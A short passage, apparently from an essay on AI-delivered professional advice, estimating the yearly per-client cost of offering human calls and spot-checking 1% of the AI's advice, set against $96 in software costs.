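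Some oversight is cheap enough to offer to everyone. If 30 of the professional's 1,000 clients ask for a 20-minute call each month, the calls take 120 hours a year and, at $100 an hour, cost $12 per client. Legion's pilot already has to transfer patients to a human if they ask. But clients often cannot tell when advice is wrong, so they do not know when to call. Checking 1% of all the advice, at 4.5 minutes a piece, would cost another $15 per client. The calls and checks together would cost $27 per client a year, on top of $96 for the software.
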